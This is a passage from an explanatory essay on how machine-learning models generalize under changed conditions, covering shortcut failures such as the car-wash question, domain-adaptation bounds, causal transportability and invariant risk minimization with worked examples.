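The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that, when pictures combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, five leading networks went by the shape in 35% of trials and by the texture in 27%. People identified the shape in 87%, but they were told to look for it and the networks were not. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that tests with conflicting cues measure only which cue a network relies on more. A network could represent shape well and still go by texture when the two conflict, like the small model above, which had learned about cows but called a cow on sand a camel.

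### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but many chatbots recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces an answer that praises the question for being trickier than it sounds and then gives three reasons to walk.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied this in seven language models whose parameters are public, so they could measure the probability of each answer directly. Their score was the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". A score above zero means that "walk" is more probable, and +2.2 means that it is about nine times as probable. At a distance of 100 metres, six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of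 the question.

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car determined a model's answer, the model's score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the score fell with distance along much the same curve in both questions. The car wash lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The six models that failed switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. This resembles the sum in the cow example, with distance corresponding to the background and the purpose of the trip to the animal.

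The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, though its curve had the same shape. Its score in favour of walking was only +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to keep its answer at driving.

A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. One that always recommends driving answers the car wash question correctly, but it also recommends driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, and tested ten models on them. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right action in nearly every trial where the requirement applied. Where it did not apply, the model acted as if it did in 18% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. The other models made this error in 12% to 39% of trials.

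The likely explanation is that most text pairs short distances with walking, and few people write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They studied only how the answers depend on the question, not the training data or the computation inside the models.

### What cases of failure can show

One well-documented failure refutes the claim that a high score on held-out data guarantees success under other conditions. The pneumonia networks also show that developers can miss such a failure, because the shortcut raised the score they would normally check. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray says that a wildlife classifier can seem very confident while working badly, and O'Shea-Wheller adds that people often don't detect a failure until it has done extensive damage.

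These cases don't show how often pairings hold in new conditions, because researchers are more likely to publish surprising failures than uneventful successes. Suppose people move 1,000 models to new settings and 50 of them fail. If researchers publish 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes, 80% of the published cases are failures, although the true failure rate is 5%.

The car-wash question became famous because chatbots got it wrong. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on a broader set of 142 questions with a hidden requirement, and average accuracy was 84%. It was 62% on questions like the car-wash one, where something has to be physically present. Even these questions were designed to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend choosing tests that most current models struggle with. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the results are a poor estimate of everyday performance.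 Likewise, the 36% that O'Shea-Wheller and Murray quote is the lowest of several results.

Unnoticed failures go unpublished, which also creates a bias in the other direction. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Studies give a better estimate of how often pairings fail when researchers choose the settings before seeing any results. Beery, Van Horn and Perona chose their test sites at random, and with cropped photographs their classifier was still right about 80% of the time at sites it had never seen, so most of what it had learned carried over. That figure is a reasonable first guess for another camera photographing the same species in the American Southwest, but it gives little guidance for a camera in Borneo.

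## When a guarantee survives a change of conditions

A classifier's accuracy in the American Southwest is weak evidence of its accuracy in Borneo unless something connects the two places. Theorists have proved that some connections are strong enough to extend a guarantee from the training distribution to a new one, and that others that look just as reasonable are not.

### Rare errors that become common

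In *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) consider a model that must predict health outcomes for the general population but was trained only on people affiliated with American universities. Those people are probably younger than average and have better access to health care. If people over 75 make up 0.1% of the training data and 10% of the population, a rule that is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else has an error rate of 0.1% at the universities and 10% in the population.

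A small sample probably won't reveal the problem. Anyone who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one person over 75 needs about 30 people from the population, but about 3,000 from the universities. The same factor of 100 appears in the general result. Suppose that the correct answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift), and that no set of cases is more than w times as common under the new distribution as in training. Each error then counts at most w times as much as before, so

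new risk ≤ w × training risk

A learner who wants a risk of at most ε under the new conditions must therefore reduce the training risk to ε/w. In the PAC bound for rules that fit all the examples, this multiplies the number of examples needed by w. For a class of 2²⁰ rules, with the error and failure probability both set at 1%, w = 100 raises that number from about 1,850 to about 185,000.

Theorists call 1/w the weight ratio. Aaronson and colleagues use a more lenient version that ignores any set of cases whose probability under the new conditions is below ε. A type of case that never occurred in training hardly affects a guarantee of 99% accuracy if it makes up 0.1% of the new cases, but if it makes up 10%, the weight ratio is zero and no number of training examples is enough.

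An engineer who knows how the inputs have changed can correct for it with importance weighting, which weights each training example by how much more or less common its input has become. In the courier's log, 100 of the 1,000 parcels went to the country, and before Christmas the country share rises to half. Each country parcel gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each town parcel 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The 11 late country parcels and 9 late town parcels now count as 55 + 5 = 60 out of 1,000. The rule "always today" has an estimated error of 6%, which agrees with the 94% same-day share calculated earlier. The estimate is noisier because 100 parcels now carry half the total weight.

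Weighting can also change which rule a learner picks. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rules that answer yes below some cut-off and no above it. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes except between 0.85 and 0.95. The best cut-off is 0.85, which is wrong only for the top 5% of inputs. If all new cases come from that top 5%, the rule is wrong every time. Those inputs are now 20 times as common, so this is the highest error rate the bound allows. A learner who puts all the weight on training examples from the top 5% picks a cut-off of 1 and makes no errors on the new cases.

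All this holds only if the old answers are still correct. If country parcels now take a day longer, giving the old country parcels more weight makes the learner rely more on outdated records.

Weights also matter when people combine several models. Suppose one model learned only from town parcels that always came the same day, and another only from remote parcels that always came later. Each is perfect on its own source. If the new parcels are an even mixture of the two, a plain average of the predictions is 0.5 for every parcel, an error of one half. Redko and colleagues report a 2008 result by Mansour and others that avoids this problem. If each model's share in the average also depends on how common the input was in that model's training source, the error on the mixture is no higher than the largest error any model makes on its own source.

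A learner can fail after even a mild shift if the original task was too hard. Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner proved a result of this kind in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012). In Pagnoni and colleagues' account, the proof divides a large set of inputs arbitrarily into two halves and assigns the answer 0 to one half and 1 to the other. Training covers both halves evenly, but all new cases come from the same half, so w is only 2. The learner just has to find out which half that is, but it can do so only if some input appears in both the labelled training sample and the unlabelled new one. With a trillion possible inputs and a limit of 1% on both the error and the probability of failure, the learner needs at least about 980,000 examples in total.

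Pagnoni and colleagues object that the task is just as hopeless without any shift, because the learner has to memorise arbitrary answers. If the hypothesis class is small enough for the task to be learnable under the training distribution, the only harm from w = 2 is that the learner needs roughly twice as many examples. The theorem still holds, but their objection makes it much less discouraging.

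### A bound with three terms

The ratio w is hard to estimate, since it depends on whichever set of cases has changed most in frequency, even if that set has nothing to do with the task. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one source will do well on another. Their bound counts only those changes in the inputs that matter to the hypothesis class. Apart from an allowance for sampling, it is

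new risk ≤ training risk + divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two rules in the class disagree on some set of inputs, and the divergence is the largest change in the probability of such a set. The last term, λ, is the sum of training risk and new risk for the best shared rule, which is the rule in the class with the lowest such sum.

The proof compares the learned rule h with the best shared rule g.

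1. When h is wrong on a new case, either g is wrong as well or the two rules disagree. The new risk of h is therefore at most the new risk of g plus the new probability that they disagree.
2. The new probability that they disagree exceeds the training probability by at most the divergence.
3. In training, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that probability is at most the training risk of h plus the training risk of g.

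Adding these up gives the bound, because the two risks of g sum to λ.

For the courier's Christmas parcels, suppose the class contains the four rules that assign "today" or "later" to town and country. Two rules can disagree about the country parcels, whose share has risen from 10% to 50%, so the divergence is 40 percentage points. The best shared rule is "always today", with λ = 2% + 6% = 8%. The bound for that rule is 2% + 40% + 8% = 50%, although its actual new risk is 6%. The weight ratio, w = 5, gives a tighter limit of 5 × 2% = 10%.

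People can estimate the divergence without knowing any answers from the new conditions. Redko and colleagues explain that this can be done by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The divergence is 1 minus the sum of the best classifier's two error rates, so it is 0 if that classifier can only guess. For rich hypothesis classes, the divergence is often large. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals was right more than 99.9% of the time, so a class that can express such a rule has a divergence of almost 1 between those hospitals, which makes the bound useless. At 95% confidence, the sampling allowance adds about 20 percentage points more, even with a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each source.

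Aaronson and colleagues criticise the bound because the divergence can reach its maximum even when there is no real difficulty. In their pixel example, when every new photograph has a yellow pixel instead of a red one, the rule that goes by the animal and the rule that swaps its answers always disagree, although they never disagreed in training. The divergence is therefore 1, even if the learner picked the right rule. This is fair in a sense, because the bound covers every rule in the class, including the one that swaps its answers, which has a risk of 100% on the new photographs. A less pessimistic guarantee has to treat the two rules differently.

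The bound's other weakness is λ, which nobody can estimate without some correct answers from the new conditions. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey include a similar term.

If a few labelled new cases are available, a learner can minimise a weighted sum of the errors on old and new cases. Under the corresponding bound, the learner should discard the old data once it has roughly d/A² labelled new cases, where d is the VC dimension and A is the divergence plus λ, including the sampling allowance. With d = 10, this threshold is 250 cases if A = 0.2 but 4,000 if A = 0.05, because data from a more similar source remain useful for longer.

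### Plausible assumptions that are not enough

The bound holds for the simplest learner, which picks a rule that fits the old data and ignores the new inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that even for an algorithm that also studies unlabelled new inputs, covariate shift and a small divergence together do not suffice, and neither do covariate shift and a small λ. In each case, for every algorithm and any amount of data, there is a situation that satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the new cases.

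The construction for a small divergence again uses rules with a cut-off, and can be illustrated with whole numbers. The training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 99, for which the correct answer is always no. The new inputs are the even numbers from 2 to 100, for which it is always yes. Each number has one fixed answer, so the covariate shift assumption holds. Two cut-off rules disagree on an unbroken stretch of numbers, where the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one. One number is 2% of each set of 50, so the divergence is only 0.02. Yet the rule "always no" makes no errors in training and is wrong about every new case. Only λ would have shown the problem, because any cut-off rule's error rates on the two sets add up to at least 100%.

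A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the learner receives the same labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers whether the correct answer for even numbers is yes or no. Whatever it answers for the even numbers, it is wrong about at least half of them in one of those two cases.

The pixel example shows why a small λ is not enough either. The correct rule could be to go by the animal, or it could be the one that swaps its answers. In both cases, the correct rule is perfect on red and yellow photographs, so λ is zero. A learner who has seen only red pixels can't tell which rule is correct, even knowing that some rule works everywhere.

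Redko and colleagues conclude that covariate shift, which researchers often assume, cannot replace a small divergence or a small λ, and that it is redundant when both are small. But covariate shift is useful when the weight ratio is positive. In both of these examples the ratio is zero, because the new inputs never occurred in training.

Unlabelled new inputs don't help with the even numbers, but they are essential in other problems. In another example from the survey, simplified here to one dimension, the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, all equally common, and the correct answers are yes, no and yes. The learner must choose a rule with a single cut-off, which can get the middle and one end right but never all three. In the new conditions, only the middle and one of the ends occur, each half the time. The learner can't tell from any amount of training data which end it will be, and a wrong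 guess can lead to an error rate of one half. A few unlabelled new inputs would be enough to show which end occurs.

### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues proved a guarantee that can still hold when pixel colour changes. It covers rules that use at most k of the n available features, and it assumes that the true rule is one of them. Given enough training examples, with high probability every such rule that fits them all has a risk of at most ε under every new distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by that rule or the true rule. There are at most 2k of these features, and the others can change in any way.

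"Match" here means that each combination of values of those features is as probable as before. The proof then takes only a few lines.

1. Whether the learned rule and the true rule agree on a case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses.
2. Those features have the same joint distribution in training and in the new conditions, so the probability of a disagreement is the same in both.
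3. By the classic PAC theorem, that probability is at most ε in training if there are enough examples. It is therefore at most ε in the new conditions as well.

The number of examples needed grows roughly as (d + k ln n)/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the rules that use a given set of k features, n is the total number of features, and ε is the allowed error rate. The k ln n term accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For k = 3, increasing n from 1,000 to a million raises it from 21 to 41.

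It isn't enough for the distributions to match on the features of the true rule alone. In the pixel example, let x₁ stand for the animal and x₂ for the pixel, with 0 for red and 1 for yellow. The true rule is x₁, and its rival x₁ ⊕ x₂ is always wrong on the new photographs, even though x₁ has the same distribution as before. The theorem gives a guarantee for the new photographs to a learner who ends up with x₁, but not to one who ends up with x₁ ⊕ x₂. If the class contains only rules with one feature, the learner can't end up with x₁ ⊕ x₂.

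No one can expect an exact match in practice, so a second version of the theorem requires only a positive weight ratio on the relevant features. Restricting the requirement to a few features helps a great deal. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no features, and the share of "yes" rises from 50% to 60% in each. The combination of 20 yeses becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as common. For a combination of three features, the factor is at most 1.2³, or about 1.7.

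If no rule in the class is perfect and the relevant features match exactly, the bound for the rule with the fewest training errors is the lowest possible training risk plus λ plus ε. This bound no longer includes the divergence, but it still includes λ, which is unknown.

Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on census data from 2024. They trained models on 81,451 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. They turned each person's answers into 711 columns, many of which had nothing obvious to do with income. They penalized the models' weights, which forced some weights to zero, and varied the strength of the penalty to get models that used few or many columns. The accuracies below count the two income groups equally.

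| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

In California, the models with 102 and 702 columns perform almost equally well, but in Texas they are more than nine points apart. The sparsest model isn't the best, because it leaves out useful information. At around 100 columns, the models began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states.

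This fits the theory but does not test it, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem is about their joint distribution, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. Sparsity may also not be the whole explanation, because accuracy in Texas drops by almost six points between the last two rows while the number of columns hardly changes. A weaker penalty allows larger weights on columns the model already uses, which may account for part of the drop.

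### Whether anyone can check the condition

The theorem covers every rule in the class that fits, so the learner doesn't need to know which features the true rule uses. But a user can't tell whether the guarantee extends to Texas without knowing those features.

For a simple model, an engineer can do half of the check without any labels. She can find the features with non-zero weights and compare their distributions in old and new inputs. If those distributions have changed, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. This is much harder for a large network, because its output usually depends to some extent on every input feature.

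But the learned rule can be wrong even if its own features haven't changed. Suppose the learned rule is x₁, the true rule is x₁ ⊕ x₂, and x₂ was 0 throughout training. Once x₂ is 1, the learned rule is wrong about every case, although x₁ has the same distribution as before. At the depot, the hidden feature is the time at which staff set "out for delivery". While they always set it in the morning, the time made no difference to the log, and probably nobody recorded it.

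Comparing all the features would be safer, but it gives up the advantage of the theorem and still misses any feature that wasn't recorded. It is more practical to use knowledge of the subject to list the features that could plausibly matter, and compare those. The list can include irrelevant features, as long as it includes every feature the true rule uses. But it shouldn't be too long, because 20 yes-or-no features already have about a million combinations.

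If the only evidence is labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs, a guarantee always depends on some premise that those data cannot confirm. The example with odd and even numbers shows why, since the data can be identical whether the learned rule is right or wrong about the new cases. In the weight-ratio result, the unchecked premise is that the correct answers have stayed the same. In the three-term bound it is that λ is small, and in the sparsity theorem it is that the true rule's features have not changed. With labelled cases from the new conditions, researchers could test the rule directly instead of relying on the premise. If they have data from several environments, they can also look for relations that hold in all of them, which gives at least some evidence about the next one.

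### Very smooth functions

Assuming that a function is smooth can support a guarantee even for inputs far outside the training range. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies models that predict a number when the true function is holomorphic. A holomorphic function takes complex inputs and equals a power series around every point. Its exact values on a short interval determine its values everywhere it can be smoothly continued. Holomorphy therefore allows only one value at each of those points, whereas without such an assumption the training distribution would be compatible with any value outside its support.

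In practice nobody has exact values, and small errors inside the training range can become enormous outside it. Suppose engineers fit a polynomial of degree n to a function on the interval from −1 to 1, and the only places where the function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, are ±2.125. The relevant quantity for predictions up to a distance ω is

ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

For ω = 1.25, ζ is 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, and for the breakdown point it is 4. Apart from a factor of n, the error of a good polynomial of degree n at 1.25 shrinks in proportion to (2/4)ⁿ, so it halves with each additional degree. But errors in the data can grow by a factor of up to n × 2ⁿ, which is about 10,000 for degree 10 and roughly doubles with each additional degree.

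Adcock and colleagues found that the trade-off is less severe with many variables. The training inputs are spread evenly over a box in which every variable lies between −1 and 1, and the function has to be smoother in later variables than in earlier ones. With m exact training examples, the largest error anywhere in a bigger box falls in proportion to

(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

where p lies between 0 and 1. For p = ½, this is log⁴ m / m. When the bigger box extends every variable by the same amount, the function's rate of improvement is the same as inside the training box. (With few variables, predictions inside the box can improve much faster than that, so stable extrapolation means giving up more.)

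There is a limit on how far the bigger box can extend, which depends on how smooth the function is. If B is the function's total roughness over all variables and s is a fixed allowance, the condition includes

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × B < s

With p = ½ and ω = 1.25, this condition becomes 7B < s. With ω = 1.5, it becomes about 17B < s, so the function must be more than twice as smooth. If the function gets smoother quickly enough from one variable to the next, the box can extend increasingly far in the later variables.

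This guarantee depends only on the box, so it holds even if all the new cases lie outside the training range. Many older bounds add a distance between the two distributions to the training error, and that distance does not shrink as the engineers collect more data. Adcock and colleagues ran experiments on problems that included a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the equations of fluid flow. The error outside the training range kept falling as the number of examples rose, though more slowly than the error inside it.

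Holomorphy is a strong assumption, as they acknowledge. It excludes most classification, because a function that jumps from "no" to "yes" is not holomorphic. Their theorem also applies only to networks specially designed to imitate polynomials, not to the networks people normally use. If every measurement is off by the same amount, the noise term in their bound eventually grows with the number of measurements, so the bound guarantees high accuracy only when the data are nearly exact, as in computer simulations.

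For some problems, the smoothness assumption can be justified without data from the new range. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of several families of differential equations, including equations for heat and diffusion, depend holomorphically on their parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. An engineer who trains a model to imitate a simulation of such an equation can therefore check the assumption mathematically, but no comparable proof exists for camera traps or chest X-rays.

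## Causal and invariant relations as a basis for transfer

Although no such proof exists for chest X-rays, doctors know a lot about what causes what. A network that detects collapsed lungs by the chest tube relies on a treatment that doctors haven't yet given when a patient reaches the emergency department. A network that uses the appearance of the lung itself should keep working there, because X-rays pass through the chest the same way everywhere.

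The general proposal is that people are justified in expecting a pairing to persist if it reflects a causal mechanism that the new conditions do not change. A mechanism here is the process by which a variable gets its value from its causes.

### A river and its gauge

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example in which the outcome has one cause and one effect. In concrete terms, suppose that rain raises the level of a river and a gauge on a bridge measures the level. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects:

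rain → river level → gauge reading

Let each quantity be the difference from its normal value, so that

level = rain + other inflow

reading = level + measuring error

Rain and other inflow each have a variance of 10, the measurement error has a variance of 1, and the three are independent. The task is to predict the level. The table gives the mean squared error of the best rule for each choice of inputs, first with a working gauge and then with a stuck one.

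| Rule | Gauge works | Stuck at 0 | Stuck at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (20/21) × reading | 0.95 | 20 | 9,090 |
| (1/11) × rain + (10/11) × reading | 0.91 | 18.3 | 8,283 |

Training on data from the working gauge leads to the third rule, which has an eleventh of the first rule's error. But the third rule relies mostly on the gauge reading, which is an effect of the level, so its error has no upper limit once someone changes how the gauge responds. The rain rule keeps its error of 10 whatever happens to the gauge. It also keeps that error in a much wetter season if the first equation still holds for heavier rain. A new dam upstream would change that equation, and the rain rule would fail too. Using the rain rule is therefore justified only on the assumption that the process producing the level has not changed.

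### Carrying a result to another population

Often only some mechanisms change. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim studied this situation in *External validity*. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can compute it for a new population from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one. To check this, researchers draw the causal graph and mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. They then use the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for such graphs, to work out what they can carry over and what they have to measure again.

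Suppose a trial in city A finds that a treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. A quarter of the patients in A are older, so the overall cure rate is 70%. In city B three quarters are older. If the cities differ only in age, then

P_B(cure | do(treat)) = Σ P_A(cure | do(treat), age) × P_B(age)

where the sum runs over the two age groups, and "do(treat)" means that someone gives the treatment instead of merely observing who gets it. The result is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

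The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting, but the graph adds a reason to weight by one variable and not another. Suppose the trial recorded who wears reading glasses but not who is older. In A, 20% of patients wear them, and the treatment cures 50% of these and 75% of the others. In B, 47% wear them, so weighting by glasses predicts a cure rate of about 63%. If B has more glasses only because a charity gives them away, the true rate is still 70%, as in A, since glasses have no effect on the disease. If B has more glasses because its patients are older, as before, the true rate is 50%. The weighted figure is wrong in both cases, and because the recorded data are identical, a correct prediction requires knowing why the cities differ.

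### Finding causes by looking for what stays the same

Researchers often don't know the causal graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) therefore reverse the argument in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If the relation between an outcome and its direct causes is the same in every environment (a setting from which data come, such as one hospital or one season), researchers can look for the causes by searching for relations that stay the same across environments.

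1. For every set of variables, test whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in all environments, with the same spread of errors around the prediction.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining set.

Suppose the river data come from two seasons that differ only in the variance of rain, which is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. There are four sets to test.

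| Variables used | First season | Second season | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level has variance 20 | Level has variance 30 | No |
| Reading | Best weight 20/21 | Best weight 30/31 | No |
| Rain | Best weight 1 | Best weight 1 | Yes |
| Rain and reading | Best weights 1/11 and 10/11 | Best weights 1/11 and 10/11 | Yes |

Two sets remain, and rain is the only variable in both, so the researchers report rain. (With few observations they might not be able to tell 20/21 from 30/31. The reading would then survive as well, and they would report nothing.)

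If each test wrongly discards a valid set at most 5% of the time, the report contains only true causes with a probability of at least 95%. The set of true causes passes its own test with that probability, and when it does, no variable outside it can be in every remaining set. This guarantee holds however many other sets are tested. With data from only one environment, the empty set always counts as invariant, so the report is empty.

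Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using data on the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the normal samples as one environment and the altered strains as another, then predicted the effects of deletions held out of the training data. Of the eight predictions that could be checked, six were correct. Random guessing would have been right 9.2% of the time, and no competing method got more than two out of eight. An unseen deletion is a real change of conditions, so this is good evidence for the proposal, although eight predictions are very few. When the researchers relaxed the requirement for how well a model must fit, nine of 21 predictions were correct.

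The method also requires a lot of computation, because the number of sets to test doubles with each added variable. In a study of which pupils go on to earn a degree, 13 attributes gave 8,192 sets, of which 1,565 passed the test. The guarantee assumes that no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of the other inflow also differs between environments, so every set fails the test, including the one with the true cause.

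### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through sets of variables makes little sense for photographs, where the variables are pixels and no single pixel causes anything of interest. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let a network compute its own features, Φ(x), and add a final rule w that turns these features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final rule is the best one in every training environment. If Rᵉ is the risk in environment e, the objective is to

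minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over w and Φ, where w must minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

This is hard to compute because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best w in each environment. The practical version fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If the slope isn't zero, multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in that environment, so the rule isn't the best one there. The number λ sets how much weight the slope gets relative to ordinary accuracy.

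For the river, consider rules of the form a × rain + b × reading, and let v be the variance of both rain and other inflow. With squared error, the slope is zero when

v(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b²

If v is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the left-hand side doubles and the right-hand side stays the same. Both sides must therefore be zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Two environments are enough here to eliminate the gauge. The remaining rules are "always predict the normal level" and "predict from rain", and the second has the lower risk.

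### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a standard set of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they reversed a random quarter of the labels, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment.

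Colour is therefore right 85% of the time in the combined training data. When colour and shape disagree there, colour is right almost twice as often (0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of all cases, compared with 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%). An ideal learner that minimises training risk would ignore shape completely and get 10% in the test. The researchers measured these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
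|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM loses 16.6 points of accuracy in training and gains almost 50 in the test. Its accuracy is fairly close to that of the network given no colour information.

The result depends on colour matching the label at different rates in the two training environments, 80% and 90%. If the rate had been 85% in both, colour would have looked just as invariant as shape, and IRM would have had no basis for discarding it. Mixing the two sets of images would also have erased the difference, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues criticise the common practice of shuffling data from different sources.

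### How many environments are enough

The digits have one misleading feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied the case of many misleading features in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of d misleading features to the label depends on the environment. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the method. If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the right rule when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its best solution generally relies on the misleading features.

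Features that vary separately across training sites can be constant in combination. Suppose two camera sites photograph cows and camels, and a classifier can use the greenness and brightness of the background. At the first site, greenness averages +3 for cows and −3 for camels, and brightness averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels. At the second site, greenness averages ±1 and brightness ±3. The sum of greenness and brightness therefore averages +4 for cows and −4 for camels at both sites. If the sum's random variation is also the same at both sites, the sum passes every test of invariance, and a rule that uses both the sum and the animal's appearance has a lower risk than one that uses appearance alone. At a site where the cows' and camels' backgrounds are swapped, the sum indicates the wrong animal. A third training site with averages of ±3 for both features would show that the sum is not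 invariant, because it would average ±6 there.

Real photographs probably have far more than two such features, and datasets rarely come from more than a few dozen sites. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved only a pessimistic bound for linear features, but they hoped fewer environments than the bound requires would often be enough, since two were enough in their experiments.

For networks that can compute nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse failure by constructing a rule that uses only the invariant features on almost all inputs from the training environments and the misleading ones elsewhere. The rule's penalty is extremely small, so IRM does almost nothing to exclude it. In an environment that differs enough from the training ones, the rule behaves like the result of plain training, and if the misleading relations are reversed there, it can be wrong about nearly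 every case. To exclude such rules, the training environments would have to cover nearly everything that could happen, and then plain training should work too.

This is a version of the grue problem, with a boundary in the space of backgrounds instead of a date. The theorem proves that such a rule exists, but not that training would produce it, and a network's bias toward simpler rules may well steer training away from it. But then the expectation of success depends on that bias as well as on invariance.

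### Comparisons under equal conditions

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, later compared plain training with eight special methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They used seven image collections, including the camera-trap photographs and the coloured digits. For each test environment, they gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented plain training was as good as the state of the art on all seven collections.

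On four of these, their plain training also beat the best published average by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. That comparison is less informative about the methods than the one within their own study, because most earlier work on two of the four used a smaller network.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also regard a method as incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings, such as λ, because someone has to choose them without seeing the new environment. If an engineer chose between the networks in the coloured-digits experiment by their accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, she would almost certainly pick the one with 87.4%, which fails in the test. She could instead hold out one training environment at a time, but this assumes that the next environment will differ from the others as they differ from each other.

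A defender of IRM can reply that most of these collections test it poorly. In all of them except the coloured digits, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not which label is right for a given picture. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that plain training should do well when people label pictures by looking at them, because the label is then an effect of the picture and the relation between them is stable. They expected invariance to help more with problems such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray.

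That reply doesn't apply to the results of *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Nastl and Hardt used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education and similar subjects. For each task, they picked out the features that plausibly influence the outcome, trained some models on only these features and others on all the features, and tested them in a different domain. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the original and the new domain. The models with only the causal features also lost at least as much accuracy between domains.

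*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) is a more recent test, with patients in critical care. It includes a theorem that a network using only direct causes has the best worst-case performance. In the experiments, however, a version of the network that used all the variables did even better. According to the paper, the other variables may contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture. For example, a symptom can reveal a cause that nobody measured.

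The river example shows why both the theorem and the experiments can be right. Suppose an engineer fits the combined rule when rain and other inflow have a variance of 10, then uses it when the variance is 20. The ideal weights have changed, so the relation isn't invariant, but the rule's mean squared error is 0.99, compared with 20 for the rain rule. The combined rule does worse than the rain rule only if something happens to the gauge. If the only possible fault is that the gauge sticks at 100, the combined rule has the lower expected error as long as the chance of this is below about 1 in 900. If the gauge would stick at 0 instead, the threshold is 52%.

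Using only causes as features gives up some accuracy to guard against changes in the other relations, and Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that this trade is not worthwhile for the ordinary differences between domains. An engineer who knows which mechanism is about to change can do better by removing only the features that depend on it. For the emergency department, she would make the network ignore the chest tube and keep everything else.

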